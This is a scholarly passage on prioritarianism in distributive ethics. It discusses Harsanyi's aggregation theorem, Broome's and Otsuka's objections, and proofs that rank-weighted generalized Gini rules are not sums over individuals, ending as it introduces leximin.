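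Difference judgements are the prioritarian's best remaining hope, but they are demanding because they require two separate rankings of changes. One orders changes by how much they benefit a person, the other by how much they add to the overall goodness of the outcome. Rabinowicz (2001), in *Prioritarianism and Uncertainty*, thinks it far from clear that we can make comparisons fine enough to tell these rankings apart. Perhaps we can do so roughly. Before deciding whom to help, we can see that curing one person's paralysis is a greater benefit than curing another's cold. Such rough comparisons would rule out many scales without singling out one, so the prioritarian would be left with a range of functions g.

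The remaining source is risk. If an outcome is exactly as good for someone as an even chance of a better one and a worse one, perhaps its value for them is halfway between the other two. vNM utilities work this way, and unlike difference judgements, they bear directly on how to rank social prospects.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi proved the connection in 1955. Take any set of outcomes, and all the prospects that give finitely many of those outcomes known probabilities, the same for everybody. Now assume three things:

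- Each person's ranking of prospects satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, so that person i has a vNM utility function uᵢ.
- The social ranking of prospects satisfies the same axioms, so that it has a vNM utility function V.
- If two prospects are equally good for every person, they are equally good overall. (This is ex ante Pareto indifference.)

Then there are constants a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every outcome x,

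V(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b

The constant b makes no difference to any comparison. Conversely, any social ranking with a V of this form satisfies Pareto indifference. But the weights can be zero or negative. For example, a malicious planner who minimises the sum of everyone's utilities satisfies all three premises. To exclude such planners, we add the premise that a prospect is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Hosoya proves that we can then choose weights that are all positive.

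Harsanyi stated his theorem in terms of preferences. Broome restated it in terms of what is better for each person and what is better overall, and the philosophical debate mostly concerns Broome's version. In it, prospects assign outcomes to states of the world, and the axioms yield a set of probabilities for each person. Rabinowicz points out that the Pareto premise implies these probabilities are the same for everyone, so we don't need to assume it.

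Harsanyi's conclusion contains a sum, although none of the premises mentions adding anything up across people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that makes this much easier to understand. Suppose there are two people, Ann and Bob, and set each one's vNM scale so that their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1. If two outcomes give Ann the same utility and also give Bob the same utility, they are equally good for both people and hence equally good overall. So we can write V(s, t) for the social utility of any outcome in which Ann's utility is s and Bob's is t. We also set V(0, 0) = 0.

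Now toss a coin. One prospect gives (s, t) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. Another gives (s, 0) on heads and (0, t) on tails. Either way Ann has an even chance of s or 0, and Bob has an even chance of t or 0. The prospects are therefore equally good for each of them, so they are equally good overall and have the same expected social utility:

½V(s, t) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(s, 0) + ½V(0, t)

Since V(0, 0) = 0, it follows that V(s, t) = V(s, 0) + V(0, t), which is already a sum with one term per person.

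It remains to show that each term is a multiple of the person's utility. Keep Bob at 0. By the construction of Ann's scale, being at s for certain is as good for her as a chance s of being at 1 and otherwise being at 0. Bob is at 0 in any case, so the two prospects are equally good overall, and V(s, 0) = s·V(1, 0). The same reasoning gives V(0, t) = t·V(0, 1). Hence

V(s, t) = V(1, 0)·s + V(0, 1)·t

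and the weights are the social utilities of giving one person their best outcome and the other their worst.

An egalitarian is likely to object to the coin toss. If s and t are equal, the first prospect guarantees equality and the second guarantees inequality, yet the Pareto premise makes them equally good. A prioritarian who maximises the expected sum of g(w) can accept this step, because that sum does not depend on how Ann's luck is correlated with Bob's. If she objects to any step, it will be the next one, where Ann's term increases linearly with s. Whether she has to object depends on whether s is an amount of well-being or just a vNM utility.

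The proof takes for granted that outcomes such as (s, 0) and (0, t) exist, so that one person's fortunes can vary freely while the other's stay put. Harsanyi made this assumption explicit only in 1992. Hosoya's proof does without it. With m possible outcomes, the difference between two prospects is a list of numbers d₁, …, dₘ, one for each outcome, which add up to zero. The prospects are equally good for person i exactly when

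d₁uᵢ(x₁) + … + dₘuᵢ(xₘ) = 0

By Pareto indifference, a list that satisfies this equation for every person also satisfies the corresponding equation for V. In linear algebra, an equation of this type can follow from others only if it is a weighted sum of them. The multipliers on people's equations are the weights a₁, …, aₙ, and the multiplier on the condition that the d's add up to zero is b. The extra generality means that the weights may not be unique. If two people have the same utility in every possible outcome, for example, we can divide their combined weight between them as we like.

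### The Sen–Weymark objection

Harsanyi took himself to have defended utilitarianism. The theorem falls short of that in two respects, and one of them is easy to repair. Even if every uᵢ is an amount of well-being, V might be 2w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ, as Rabinowicz observes, and no utilitarian wants person 1 to count double. To exclude this we need comparisons of well-being between people, together with a principle of impartiality on which it makes no difference who is at which level. The reasoning that gave a prioritarian sum a single function g then gives everyone the same function u here, apart from constants that cancel:

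V = u(w₁) + … + u(wₙ)

The other gap concerns the shape of u. V ranks outcomes as utilitarians do if u is a straight line, but it is a prioritarian sum if u is strictly concave, and nothing in Harsanyi's premises favours either shape. The economist Amartya Sen pressed this objection in the 1970s, and John Weymark later made it precise. Sen thought Harsanyi had found an elegant way to represent certain rankings, which has little to do with utilitarianism proper. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin, economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to endorse Sen's critique without examining it further, while those who worked with utilitarian sums made little effort to answer it.

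Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, reads vNM theory as ordinal, as Sen does. On this reading, the theory yields only numbers that put prospects in the right order, whereas Harsanyi needs numbers whose differences are meaningful. Suppose that a prospect is better for Ann the higher the expected square root of her well-being. An even chance of 81 or 4 has an expected root of 5.5, so it is as good for her as 30.25 for certain. We can label this prospect 5.5 or 30.25, and labelling every prospect by either method gives the same order. The first method is convenient because a prospect's label is the expected value of its outcomes' labels, but this does not show that the label measures how much good the prospect does her. Weymark accepts that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse have identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen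 overlooked, but he does not think their proposal gives Harsanyi the normative support he needs.

The theorem implies utilitarianism only if we also assume Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when it gives that person higher expected well-being. Under this hypothesis, u must be linear. Broome eventually accepted the hypothesis, but admitted that it looks implausible at first because it rules out the view that risk to well-being is itself bad.

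Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence of risk neutrality about well-being. By impartiality, everyone has the same u, so there is one correct attitude to risk in well-being for all of us. That is surprising, but if there must be only one, neutrality seems the natural candidate because it treats gains and losses symmetrically. This argument is unlikely to persuade a prioritarian, since whether equal gains and losses should count equally is very close to the question in dispute.

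Hosoya proves that the vNM scale and the difference scale must be the same if both kinds of utility can be added up to give the social ranking. Suppose that Ann's vNM utility is the square root of her difference-based utility, and that some improvement in Bob's life raises his vNM utility by 1. If overall goodness is the sum of vNM utilities, Bob's improvement is as good as a rise in Ann's difference-based utility from 0 to 1, from 1 to 4, or from 4 to 9. But if overall goodness is also the sum of difference-based utilities, Bob's improvement must be worth 1, 3 and 5 units at the same time.

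Hosoya takes this apparent support for Harsanyi as a warning that one premise, Pareto indifference for prospects, is much stronger than it seems. When a prospect affects only one person, the premise requires society to share that person's attitude to risk exactly, and Hosoya thinks people who act for society should be more careful than that. A prioritarian can object earlier in the argument. To add up difference-based utilities, the proof assumes that if two changes are equally large for each person, they are equally large improvements overall. Hosoya finds this unproblematic, but a prioritarian denies it because equally large benefits matter more when people are worse off.

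### A prioritarian sum that satisfies Harsanyi's premises

Suppose, then, that we measure well-being by differences and drop the Bernoulli premise. Let h be the function that governs risk for each individual, so that a prospect is better for a person the higher the expected value of h(w). If h is the same function as g, the prioritarian sum satisfies everything Harsanyi asked for. Take the rule that ranks social prospects by the expected value of g(w₁) + … + g(wₙ). It maximises the expected value of a function of outcomes, so it satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. And because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values,

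E[g(w₁) + … + g(wₙ)] = E[g(w₁)] + … + E[g(wₙ)]

Each term on the right measures how good the prospect is for one person. If two prospects are equally good for everyone, each person's term is the same in both, so the totals are equal. If one prospect is better for someone and worse for nobody, its total is higher. The rule therefore satisfies ex ante Pareto in full, and it passes the weighted-sum test with equal weights.

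For example, let g and h both be the square root. Ann and Bob can each have 36 for certain, or they can toss a coin that puts one of them at 81 and the other at 4. For each of them, the expected square root is 6 with the certain option and 5.5 with the coin toss, so certainty is better for both. The prioritarian also prefers certainty, because the expected sum of square roots is 12 rather than 11. The utilitarian who maximises expected total well-being chooses the coin toss, because the total is 85 rather than 72, but this is worse for both Ann and Bob in prospect. Without the Bernoulli premise, and with h equal to g, prioritarians therefore satisfy ex ante Pareto and utilitarians violate it, which reverses the usual complaint against prioritarians. If h is neither linear nor equivalent to g, both violate it.

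On this approach, the function for risk to one person matches the function for priority between people because Harsanyi's theorem, together with impartiality, requires the social ranking to add up the same function that governs individual risk. Someone who accepts the premises, and believes that risk to well-being is bad in itself, can therefore derive a prioritarian sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk regard this link between the correct attitude to risk in a single life and the correct attitude to inequality between lives as the theorem's real significance. Risk neutrality leads to utilitarianism, and risk aversion leads to prioritarianism.

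### Broome's measurement argument

Broome challenges this kind of prioritarian to say what w is. The prioritarian accepts that vNM utilities, which are g(w), put each person's prospects in the right order, but also believes in another quantity, w, which puts them in the same order but spaces them differently. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome doubted that there is any such quantity. He thought that we use amounts of good only when we weigh one difference in good against another, so the notion must get its meaning from that weighing.

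In the square-root example, 36 for certain is as good for Ann as an even chance of 100 or 4, since the roots of 100 and 4 average 6. The chance of going up from 36 to 100 balances the chance of going down to 4. The prioritarian describes this as a possible gain of 64 units against a possible loss of 32, with the loss counting for more per unit. On Broome's view, that description has no content. Just as two things that balance on a pair of scales have the same weight, two changes that balance in a prospect contain the same amount of good. So the gain and the loss are equal, Ann's vNM utility is her well-being, and the Bernoulli premise is true because of how we measure well-being. The prioritarian then has no untransformed quantity to which g could apply, so there is no gap between the amount of someone's well-being and its value. This gives the rescaling argument the reason for step 4 that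 it lacked.

The strength of this reason depends on there being no other way to compare differences in well-being, a claim about the concept of well-being that many people reject. If Ann can judge that going from 36 to 100 would improve her life more than going from 4 to 36, and still think the gamble a bad one, then she has the further quantity that the prioritarian needs. Broome himself later drew back. Rabinowicz reports that by 1999 Broome thought it made good sense to say that it is better for a given amount of good to come to one person than to another, and hence to distinguish an amount of good from how much it counts.

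Greaves defends Harsanyi with a more cautious claim. She argues that "well-being" has never referred to one precise quantity, so we cannot ask whether vNM utility correctly measures a quantity we had already identified. Similarly, we can agree that one box is bigger than another, but "twice the size" could refer to volume, height or surface area. If "amount of well-being" is imprecise in the same way, we can make it precise by adopting the Bernoulli premise, and utilitarianism is then true on the resulting scale. In that case, Harsanyi has done as much for utilitarianism as anyone could coherently ask.

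This may be right about the word, but if usage leaves the scale open, we can also adopt the difference scale, on which the same social ranking is prioritarian. A prioritarian could accept everything Greaves argues for and conclude only that "utilitarian" and "prioritarian" are two admissible descriptions of one view.

### Keeping the Bernoulli premise

Rabinowicz gives Broome a different answer, which needs no second scale. He accepts the Bernoulli premise, so we can read amounts of well-being off prospects in the usual way, and he applies g to those amounts, but he gives up ex ante Pareto. He argues that the weights prioritarians attach to benefits are moral weights and don't affect how good a prospect is for the person who faces it. He sees the priority view as a response to John Rawls's complaint that utilitarians ignore the distinction between persons. If that is what motivates it, the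 weights belong in trade-offs between different people, not between the possible futures of one person. Rabinowicz adds that Parfit confirmed this reading to him.

His example has two people and two equally likely states:

| | Prospect x, state 1 | Prospect x, state 2 | Prospect y, state 1 | Prospect y, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 10 | 10 | 16 | 5 |
| Second person | 10 | 10 | 5 | 16 |

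Each person has an expected well-being of 10.5 under y and 10 under x, so by the Bernoulli premise y is better for both. But whichever state occurs, y leaves one person at 16 and the other at 5, and a prioritarian may well think that worse than having both at 10. For example, if we add the square roots of their well-being, the total is 6.24 under y and 6.32 under x, which makes x better overall even though y is better for each person.

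Broome's argument does not apply to this view. Deriving the scale of well-being from risky prospects removes the difference between well-being and its value only if ex ante Pareto holds, because that premise makes the social ranking a sum of untransformed vNM utilities. Without it, Ann's vNM utility can measure her well-being while the overall goodness of an outcome is a sum of concave functions of each person's vNM utility. A critic who treats the transformed utilities as well-being will then be wrong about which prospects are better for Ann. Rabinowicz still accepts Pareto for certain outcomes, which he thinks is all a prioritarian needs to claim that only people's well-being matters.

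Otsuka thinks that this is too much to accept, and he argues from a case with only one person at stake, so that fairness between people plays no part. A teenage boy has an even chance of developing a severe disability. His aunt, a manager, must decide at once whether to post his parent to a city, where treatment would help him somewhat if he becomes disabled, or to a suburb, where he would flourish if he stays healthy. She does not know which he would prefer. The suburb would benefit him slightly more if he stays healthy than the city would if he becomes disabled. Suppose his well-being would be 20 in the city and 21.2 in the suburb if he stays healthy, and 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb if he becomes disabled. The suburb then has the higher expected well-being, 15.1 against 15. But if g is the square root, the city has the higher expected moral value, 3.82 against 3.80, so a prioritarian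 aunt must choose the city.

But on Otsuka's view, the numbers 21.2 and 9 measure well-being by what someone would prefer out of self-interest if they were fully informed and rational, and such preferences satisfy the vNM axioms. The boy's utilities therefore already reflect how much it would matter to him to get help if his life went badly. Giving that possibility extra weight is double counting, and it leads the aunt to act against the rational interests of the only person affected. Otsuka adds that the result does not depend on the independence axiom, because a similar case arises for theories that relax it to allow for Allais's pattern of choices, as long as they still derive the size of utilities from preferences between prospects.

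Parfit replied that the boy could rationally prefer the city, since there is one chance in two that he would be very badly off, and the city would then be better for him. Otsuka answers that if this preference were rational, the city would have the higher expected utility, contrary to the description of the case. That follows if utilities come from preferences about risk, but not if they come from judgements of differences. In that case, because h is concave, the city can be the better prospect for the boy even if the suburb has the higher expected well-being. The aunt who chooses the city then does what is best for him and counts his possible bad future only once. Otsuka grants that a prioritarian could avoid the objection by finding a measure that does not rest on attitudes to risk, but he doubts that a satisfactory one exists.

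The charge of double counting therefore applies to the prioritarian who keeps the Bernoulli premise, but not to the one whose g is the same as h. The second never has to overrule people about prospects that concern only themselves. But she cannot say, as Parfit did according to Rabinowicz, that her weights are purely moral, because on her view the same curve already applies when Ann weighs her own possible futures and nobody else is involved.

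## Rank-weighted rules and why they are not sums over individuals

Both sides in the dispute over rescaling agree that a prioritarian who adds up g(w) ranks distributions by a sum with one term per person, but they disagree about what the terms measure. That dispute does not arise for rank-weighted rules, the other main way of giving extra weight to the worse off. These rules leave well-being untransformed and weight it by each person's rank. No sum in which each person's term depends only on their own well-being gives the same ordering of distributions.

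To score a distribution, we list the well-being numbers from lowest to highest, w₍₁₎ ≤ w₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ w₍ₙ₎, and multiply each by a weight that belongs to its place in the list:

W = k₁w₍₁₎ + k₂w₍₂₎ + … + kₙw₍ₙ₎

The weights are positive and decreasing, so k₁ > k₂ > … > kₙ > 0. If two people are tied, it makes no difference which we list first.

With three people, a rank-weighted rule might give weight 3 to the worst off, 2 to the next and 1 to the best off. If Able, Baker and Rick have utilities (50, 100, 70), the score is 3 × 50 + 2 × 70 + 1 × 100 = 390. The distribution (54, 90, 70) has a lower total but scores slightly higher, at 162 + 140 + 90 = 392, because Able's gain of 4 is multiplied by 3 and Baker's loss of 10 only by 1. The second distribution is better only if k₁, the weight on the worst off, is more than two and a half times k₃, the weight on the best off.

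Economists call these rules *generalized Gini* rules, after the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (Nebel 2020) uses the standard version, whose weights are the odd numbers. The best-off person gets 1, the next 3, the next 5 and so on. Dividing by n², where n is the number of people, makes the weights add up to one. From worst-off to best-off, the weights are then ¾ and ¼ for two people, and 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 for three, so (50, 100, 70) scores about 62.2. When the weights add up to one, an equal distribution at any level scores that level, so the score is also the equally distributed equivalent. The score here is about 15 per cent below the average of 73.3, and that percentage is the Gini coefficient of the distribution.

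### A continuous score

The rule satisfies anonymity because the weights depend only on places, and strong Pareto because every weight is positive. It satisfies Pigou–Dalton because a transfer moves well-being from a place with a smaller weight to one with a larger weight. For example, moving 10 units from Baker to Able in (50, 100, 70) raises the score by 10 × (3 − 1) = 20. If a transfer changes the order of places, we can split it into steps that stop whenever two people become equally well off, and the same argument applies to each step.

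The score is continuous, even though a person's weight changes abruptly when they overtake somebody. Suppose Able climbs from 69 to 71 while Rick stays at 70 and Baker at 100. When Able passes Rick, Able's weight drops from 3 to 2 and Rick's rises from 2 to 3. The two are at the same level when they trade weights, so the trade leaves the score unchanged. The score rises from 447 to 450 as Able reaches 70, then more slowly to 452 as Able reaches 71.

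We can also compute the score without ranking anyone. We assign the three weights to the three people in every possible way, add up the weighted levels each time, and take the lowest total. For (50, 100, 70) the six totals are 390, 410, 420, 460, 470 and 490, and the lowest is the score we had before. This always works, because if a better-off person has a heavier weight than a worse-off person, swapping their weights lowers the total. In the assignment that gives 410, Rick has weight 3 and Able weight 2. Swapping them lowers the total by (3 − 2) × (70 − 50) = 20, to 390.

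Each of the six totals is a weighted sum over people, in which Able, Baker and Rick have fixed weights whatever happens to them. The rank-weighted score is the minimum of these six functions, so it is continuous, because the minimum of finitely many continuous functions is continuous. The rule therefore passes the ordinal test, even though its score is not a sum over people.

### An unaffected person can reverse the ranking

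The rank-weighted rule fails the additive test, because changing Rick's utility by the same amount in both distributions can reverse their ranking. With Rick at 70, we found that (54, 90, 70) is better than (50, 100, 70), by 392 to 390. With Rick at 10, the order from worst off to best off becomes Rick, Able, Baker, so (50, 100, 10) scores 30 + 100 + 100 = 230 and (54, 90, 10) scores 30 + 108 + 90 = 228. The distribution that is worse for Able and better for Baker now ranks higher.

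Suppose that some functions v₁, v₂ and v₃, one each for Able, Baker and Rick, represented this ranking as a sum. The first comparison would require

v₁(54) + v₂(90) + v₃(70) > v₁(50) + v₂(100) + v₃(70)

and the second would require

v₁(50) + v₂(100) + v₃(10) > v₁(54) + v₂(90) + v₃(10)

Rick's term is the same on both sides of each inequality, so it cancels. The first inequality becomes v₁(54) + v₂(90) > v₁(50) + v₂(100), and the second becomes the same inequality with < in place of >, so no functions v₁ and v₂ can satisfy both.

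The reversal happens because Able's rank depends on Rick's level. When Rick is at 70, Able is worst off and a gain of 4 adds 12 to the score. When Rick is at 10, Able is second worst off and the same gain adds only 8. Baker's loss takes off 10 in both cases. If Rick were at 120, better off than both, Able's gain would add 12 again, but Baker would have weight 2 and the loss would take off 20. The arrangement (54, 90) for Able and Baker scores higher than (50, 100) when Rick is between 52 and 92, and lower when Rick is outside that range.

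A prioritarian sum can rank either option higher, but its ranking must be the same whatever Rick's level is. Adding up square roots or logarithms favours (50, 100), and adding up −1/w favours (54, 90).

The result doesn't depend on the particular weights 3, 2 and 1. Suppose Able is worse off than Baker and loses one unit. To make up for it, Baker must gain k₂/k₃ units if Rick is below both of them, k₁/k₃ if Rick is between them, and k₁/k₂ if Rick is above both. With our weights these rates are 2, 3 and 1.5. Separability requires all three rates to be equal, but k₁/k₃ = (k₁/k₂) × (k₂/k₃), so the shared rate would have to equal its own square. The only positive number that does is 1, so separability holds only if the three weights are equal. The same reasoning applies to any three neighbouring places in a larger population.

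### The proof for two people

With only two people, strong Pareto already guarantees separability, so we need a different proof.

Let Ann and Bob be the two people, and let the score be twice the lower level plus the higher. Then (0, 4) and (1, 2) are equally good, since both score 4. And (1, 12) and (6, 4) are equally good, since both score 14. If functions v₁ for Ann and v₂ for Bob represented the ranking as a sum, we would have

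v₁(0) + v₂(4) = v₁(1) + v₂(2)

v₁(1) + v₂(12) = v₁(6) + v₂(4)

Now add the two equations. The terms v₁(1) and v₂(4) appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

v₁(0) + v₂(12) = v₁(6) + v₂(2)

So (0, 12) and (6, 2) would have to be equally good. But (0, 12) scores 12 and (6, 2) scores 2 × 2 + 6 = 10.

This violates the cancellation condition, which a two-person ranking must satisfy to have an additive representation. The violation arises from (6, 4) and (6, 2), the only distributions in the example in which Ann is better off than Bob. If Ann were never better off than Bob, the condition would hold, because the rule would always add twice Ann's level to Bob's level, which is a sum over individuals.

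The construction works for any two unequal positive weights. If the lower level counts k times as much as the higher, then (0, k + 2) ties with (1, 2), and (1, k² + 2k + 4) ties with (k + 4, k + 2). A sum would force a tie between (0, k² + 2k + 4) and (k + 4, 2), but their scores differ by k(k − 1). This difference is 2 when k = 2, as above, and zero only when k = 1.

### Why rescaling cannot help

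Neither proof assumes anything about the functions v₁, v₂ and v₃, which could differ from person to person, curve in any way or have jumps. The proofs therefore still apply if a critic replaces Able's well-being with its square root, Baker's with its logarithm and Rick's with some other function, because the total is still a sum of functions of each person's own well-being. Applying an increasing function to the total doesn't avoid the result either, since it leaves the ranking unchanged.

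The rescaling argument therefore does not apply to a rank-weighted rule, which has no sum of g(w) whose terms a critic could rename. Some rules combine both kinds of priority by applying a concave g to each person's well-being and then weighting the results by rank. These rules also fail the additive test, because they become ordinary rank-weighted rules when we measure well-being in units of g(w), and we can repeat the two proofs in those units.

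The score of (50, 100, 70) is the sum of 150 for Able, 100 for Baker and 140 for Rick. These numbers measure how much each person's well-being contributes to the score, which depends on how well off the others are. If Rick falls from 70 to 10, Able's number falls from 150 to 100, even though Able's life is exactly as good as before. Able's number therefore cannot be a utility, which would measure how well off Able is.

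With the weights 3, 2 and 1, a sum can represent the ranking if we allow terms for pairs of people. The score equals the total well-being plus, for each pair, the well-being of the worse-off member. For (50, 100, 70) that is 220 + 50 + 50 + 70 = 390. The pair terms make the comparison between Able's interests and Baker's depend on Rick's well-being, as in Broome's rule of multiplying people's well-being in pairs.

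If each person's vNM utility depends only on that person's well-being, Harsanyi's theorem implies that a social ranking satisfying its premises must order riskless outcomes by a weighted sum of those utilities, with one term per person. A rank-weighted rule isn't such a sum. So if individuals satisfy Harsanyi's conditions on them, a planner who ranks riskless outcomes by a rank-weighted rule must violate one of his conditions on the social ranking, whatever the individuals' attitudes to risk, while a planner who uses a prioritarian sum can satisfy them all.

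### Where the rule does behave like a sum

The proofs rely on somebody changing places. Among all distributions in which Able is worst off and Baker best off, with Rick between them or level with one of them, the score is simply

W = 3w(Able) + 2w(Rick) + w(Baker)

Among distributions that rank three people in the same order, the rule is a weighted sum over people and satisfies separability. Three people can be ranked in six orders, so the full rule consists of six weighted sums. When people are tied, more than one order applies, and the sums for those orders agree. With ten people there are more than three million such sums.

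A policy adviser who knows that a reform will not change anyone's place can thus apply a rank-weighted rule by giving each person a fixed weight. This goes wrong if the reform changes the order. Suppose the starting distribution is (50, 100, 70), and a reform would raise Able by 15 and lower Rick by 20. With the old weights, the gain counts for 45 and the loss for 40, so the reform looks like an improvement. But in the new distribution, (65, 100, 50), Rick is worst off, and the score is 150 + 130 + 100 = 380, which is 10 lower than before. When the order changes, the old weights always make the reform look better than it is, because the true score is the lowest of the six totals and the old weights give one of the others.

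Equal weights remove the problem, because nobody's weight then depends on their rank. The score is a multiple of total utility, so the rule is utilitarian. *On weighted utilitarianism and an application* (Balasubramanian 2014) defines the generalized Gini family broadly enough to include this case, requiring only that no weight be larger than the one before it. The definition also allows weights of zero, so at the other extreme the family includes the rule that ranks outcomes only by the worst-off person's utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes both extremes by requiring weights to be positive and strictly decreasing.

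A sum may also match the ranking of a rank-weighted rule by chance when there are few options. Three of the distributions from the first proof are (54, 90, 70), (50, 100, 70) and (50, 100, 10). Fixed weights of 3 for Able, 1 for Baker and 2 for Rick give them totals of 392, 390 and 270, which puts them in the right order. The rank-weighted rule gives the last one 230 instead of 270, but the ranking is the same. Once we add the fourth distribution, (54, 90, 10), no sum fits. For any finite set of options, a sum fits exactly when a finite list of linear inequalities has a solution. There is one inequality for each comparison, and the unknowns are the values of the individual functions at the levels that occur. Someone who has observed only a small set of choices may therefore be unable to tell whether a rank-weighted rule or a sum produced them.

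Rank-weighted rules and prioritarian sums also agree about a large class of comparisons, which we can identify by adding up well-being from the worst-off person upward. In (50, 100, 70), the worst-off person has 50, the worst-off two have 120, and all three have 220. In (60, 90, 70), the totals are 60, 130 and 220. Bossert and Dutta (2018), in *The Measurement of Welfare Change*, cite a result that Anthony Shorrocks and Nanak Kakwani found independently in the 1980s. If none of one distribution's totals is lower than the other's and at least one is higher, every welfare function that satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and Pigou–Dalton ranks that distribution higher. Both kinds of prioritarian must therefore prefer (60, 90, 70). They can disagree when the running totals cross. For (54, 90, 70), the totals are 54, 124 and 214, which are higher than those of (50, 100, 70) at the first two steps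 and lower at the third.

### Weymark's axiom

Rank-weighted rules violate separability, but they satisfy a weaker independence condition that can be used to characterize them. Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, introduced the family to welfare economics and characterized it with an axiom about incomes called "weak independence of income source". In Bossert and Dutta's formulation, the axiom applies to lists of incomes ordered from lowest to highest. If x, y and z are three such lists, x + z must be at least as good as y + z exactly when x is at least as good as y.

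The axiom's name suggests an application. Suppose that people earn wages and also receive income from property, and that they rank in the same order by either source. If property income is the same under two wage policies, it should not affect which policy is better. The axiom has the same form when applied to well-being. With well-being listed in the order Able, Rick, Baker, (54, 70, 90) is better than (50, 70, 100) by 392 to 390. Adding (0, 10, 20) to both lists raises the totals to 432 and 430, which does not change the ranking or the margin.

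The restriction to ordered lists is essential. If we add 60 to Able alone, the lists become (110, 70, 100) and (114, 70, 90). Able is now best off in both, and the first list is better, with a score of 520 against 504. Balasubramanian reports a 1977 theorem by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers on such additions. If adding any constant to each person's well-being, possibly a different one for each person, never affects the ranking, then anonymity and weak Pareto imply utilitarianism.

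In the ordered case, the axiom produces a weighted sum in a few steps. The first is to show that only the differences between two lists matter. Suppose x, y, x′ and y′ are ordered lists and x − y = x′ − y′. Then x + y′ = x′ + y. By the axiom, adding y′ to both x and y does not change how they compare, and adding y to both x′ and y′ does not change how those compare. Both additions produce the same pair of lists, x + y′ and y + y′, so x compares with y just as x′ compares with y′. In our example, any ordered list that gains 4 at the bottom place and loses 10 at the top, and remains in order, must therefore become better.

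We can then sort differences into improvements, changes for the worse and neutral changes, which leave things equally good. Two successive improvements make an improvement, and by continuity a gradual move from an improvement to a change for the worse passes through a neutral change. The neutral changes therefore form a flat surface through zero, like a plane in three dimensions, with all the improvements on one side. The weights are the coefficients in the equation of that surface, one for each place. Strong Pareto makes them positive, and Pigou–Dalton makes them decrease from the worst-off place to the best-off. Anonymity extends the rule to lists that are not in order.

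Bossert and Dutta derive the same linear form by comparing changes in welfare over time. They require welfare to have risen equally in two countries whenever each place in the order gained as much in one country as in the other. For any two ordered lists, there is a list halfway between them. Each place changes as much between the first list and the halfway list as between the halfway list and the second, so the two changes must be equally large improvements, and the halfway list must have the average of the two lists' scores. A function with this property for every pair of ordered lists has to be linear as long as the order stays the same.

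### Ebert's weaker separability

Weymark's axiom involves adding lists together, so a linear rule is unsurprising. In *Rawls and Bentham reconciled*, Udo Ebert (1988) started from an assumption closer to separability and characterized social rankings whose scores are sums over the components of the ordered list. This class includes utilitarianism and rules that depend almost entirely on a single position in the list, such as the worst off.

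His version of separability, which Sakamoto (2021) calls rank-separability in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality*, also compares only ordered lists. If two lists have the same level at some place, replacing it in both with another level must not affect how they compare, as long as both lists remain in order. For example, (50, 70, 100) and (54, 70, 90) both have 70 in the middle. We can change this to anything from 54 to 90, and the second list stays ahead by 2. We cannot change it to 10, because both lists would then be out of order. The lists (10, 50, 100) and (10, 54, 90) share their bottom level instead. The axiom lets us vary that level too, but it doesn't require these two lists to compare the same way as the earlier two.

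Balasubramanian finds this restriction strange and thinks it makes little moral sense apart from full separability. His objection is reasonable, because the usual reason for separability is that unaffected people have nothing at stake. Rank-separability concerns places in the ranking, and the person in the middle place of one distribution may be at the bottom of the other, with a great deal at stake. The axiom therefore needs a different justification.

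Its mathematical role is clearer. With at least three places, we can apply the additive representation theorem to small regions in which nobody's place changes, and then join the regions together. The result is

W = g₁(w₍₁₎) + g₂(w₍₂₎) + … + gₙ(w₍ₙ₎)

with a separate increasing function for each place. Pivato (2019), in *Rank-additive population ethics*, calls such rules rank-additive. They are sums over places rather than over people. If all the functions are the same, the sum over places is also a sum over people, and we have either a utilitarian or a prioritarian sum, depending on whether the function is linear or concave. If each gᵢ is a multiple of well-being, the rule is rank-weighted.

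To get from this large class to the rank-weighted rules, we add the condition that the ranking stays the same when we change the unit of well-being for everybody, or add the same amount to everybody's level. Suppose the functions have slopes. The rate at which we may trade well-being between two places is then the ratio of their functions' slopes at the two levels. We can turn any two unequal levels into any other two in the same order by changing the unit and zero point. For instance, multiplying by 4 and subtracting 190 turns 50 and 70 into 10 and 90. The condition therefore requires the rate to be the same for every pair of unequal levels. If we hold the higher level fixed and vary the lower one, the slope at the lower place cannot change, so its function is a straight line. A similar argument applies to the other places. Balasubramanian proves the result without assuming slopes, and Pigou–Dalton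 again makes the weights descend.

Balasubramanian notes that, for two people, the same condition on units and zero points yields the rule without any form of separability. By continuity and strong Pareto, some level e makes (e, e) exactly as good as (0, 1). Changing the unit and zero point turns 0 and 1 into any lower level a and higher level b, and turns e into (1 − e)a + eb. The equally distributed equivalent of every unequal pair is therefore this weighted average of its two levels. If e is one third, the lower level counts twice as much as the higher, which is the rule in the two-person proof. Pigou–Dalton requires e to be less than one half.

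A rank-weighted rule can satisfy the condition on units and zero points, which no prioritarian sum does, but it is not separable. Sakamoto thinks that if we accept the condition, we have good reason to prefer rank weights. If we also required full separability and minimal equity, only utilitarianism and leximin would remain, and he regards utilitarianism as insensitive to distribution and leximin as insensitive to the total.

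But Sakamoto also argues, much as Nebel does about doubling, that the condition as economists usually state it confuses a change of units with a real change in people's lives. If that is right, measurement does not require the functions g₁, …, gₙ to be straight lines. Sakamoto therefore defends the wider class, including rules that apply a concave function to well-being and then weight the results by rank. Such rules give priority to people both for having low well-being and for being worse off than others.

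## Leximin, a ranking that may have no utility function at all

Prioritarian sums and rank-weighted rules both limit the priority of the worse off. If a worse-off person's loss is small enough, a gain to someone better off can outweigh it. *Leximin* has no such limit. It compares two distributions by the level of the worst-off person in each. If those levels are equal, it compares the second worst off, then the third, and so on. So (54, 90, 70) is better than (50, 100, 70), and it would still be better if Baker's level in the second distribution were a million. Two distributions are equally good only if they contain the same levels in some order.

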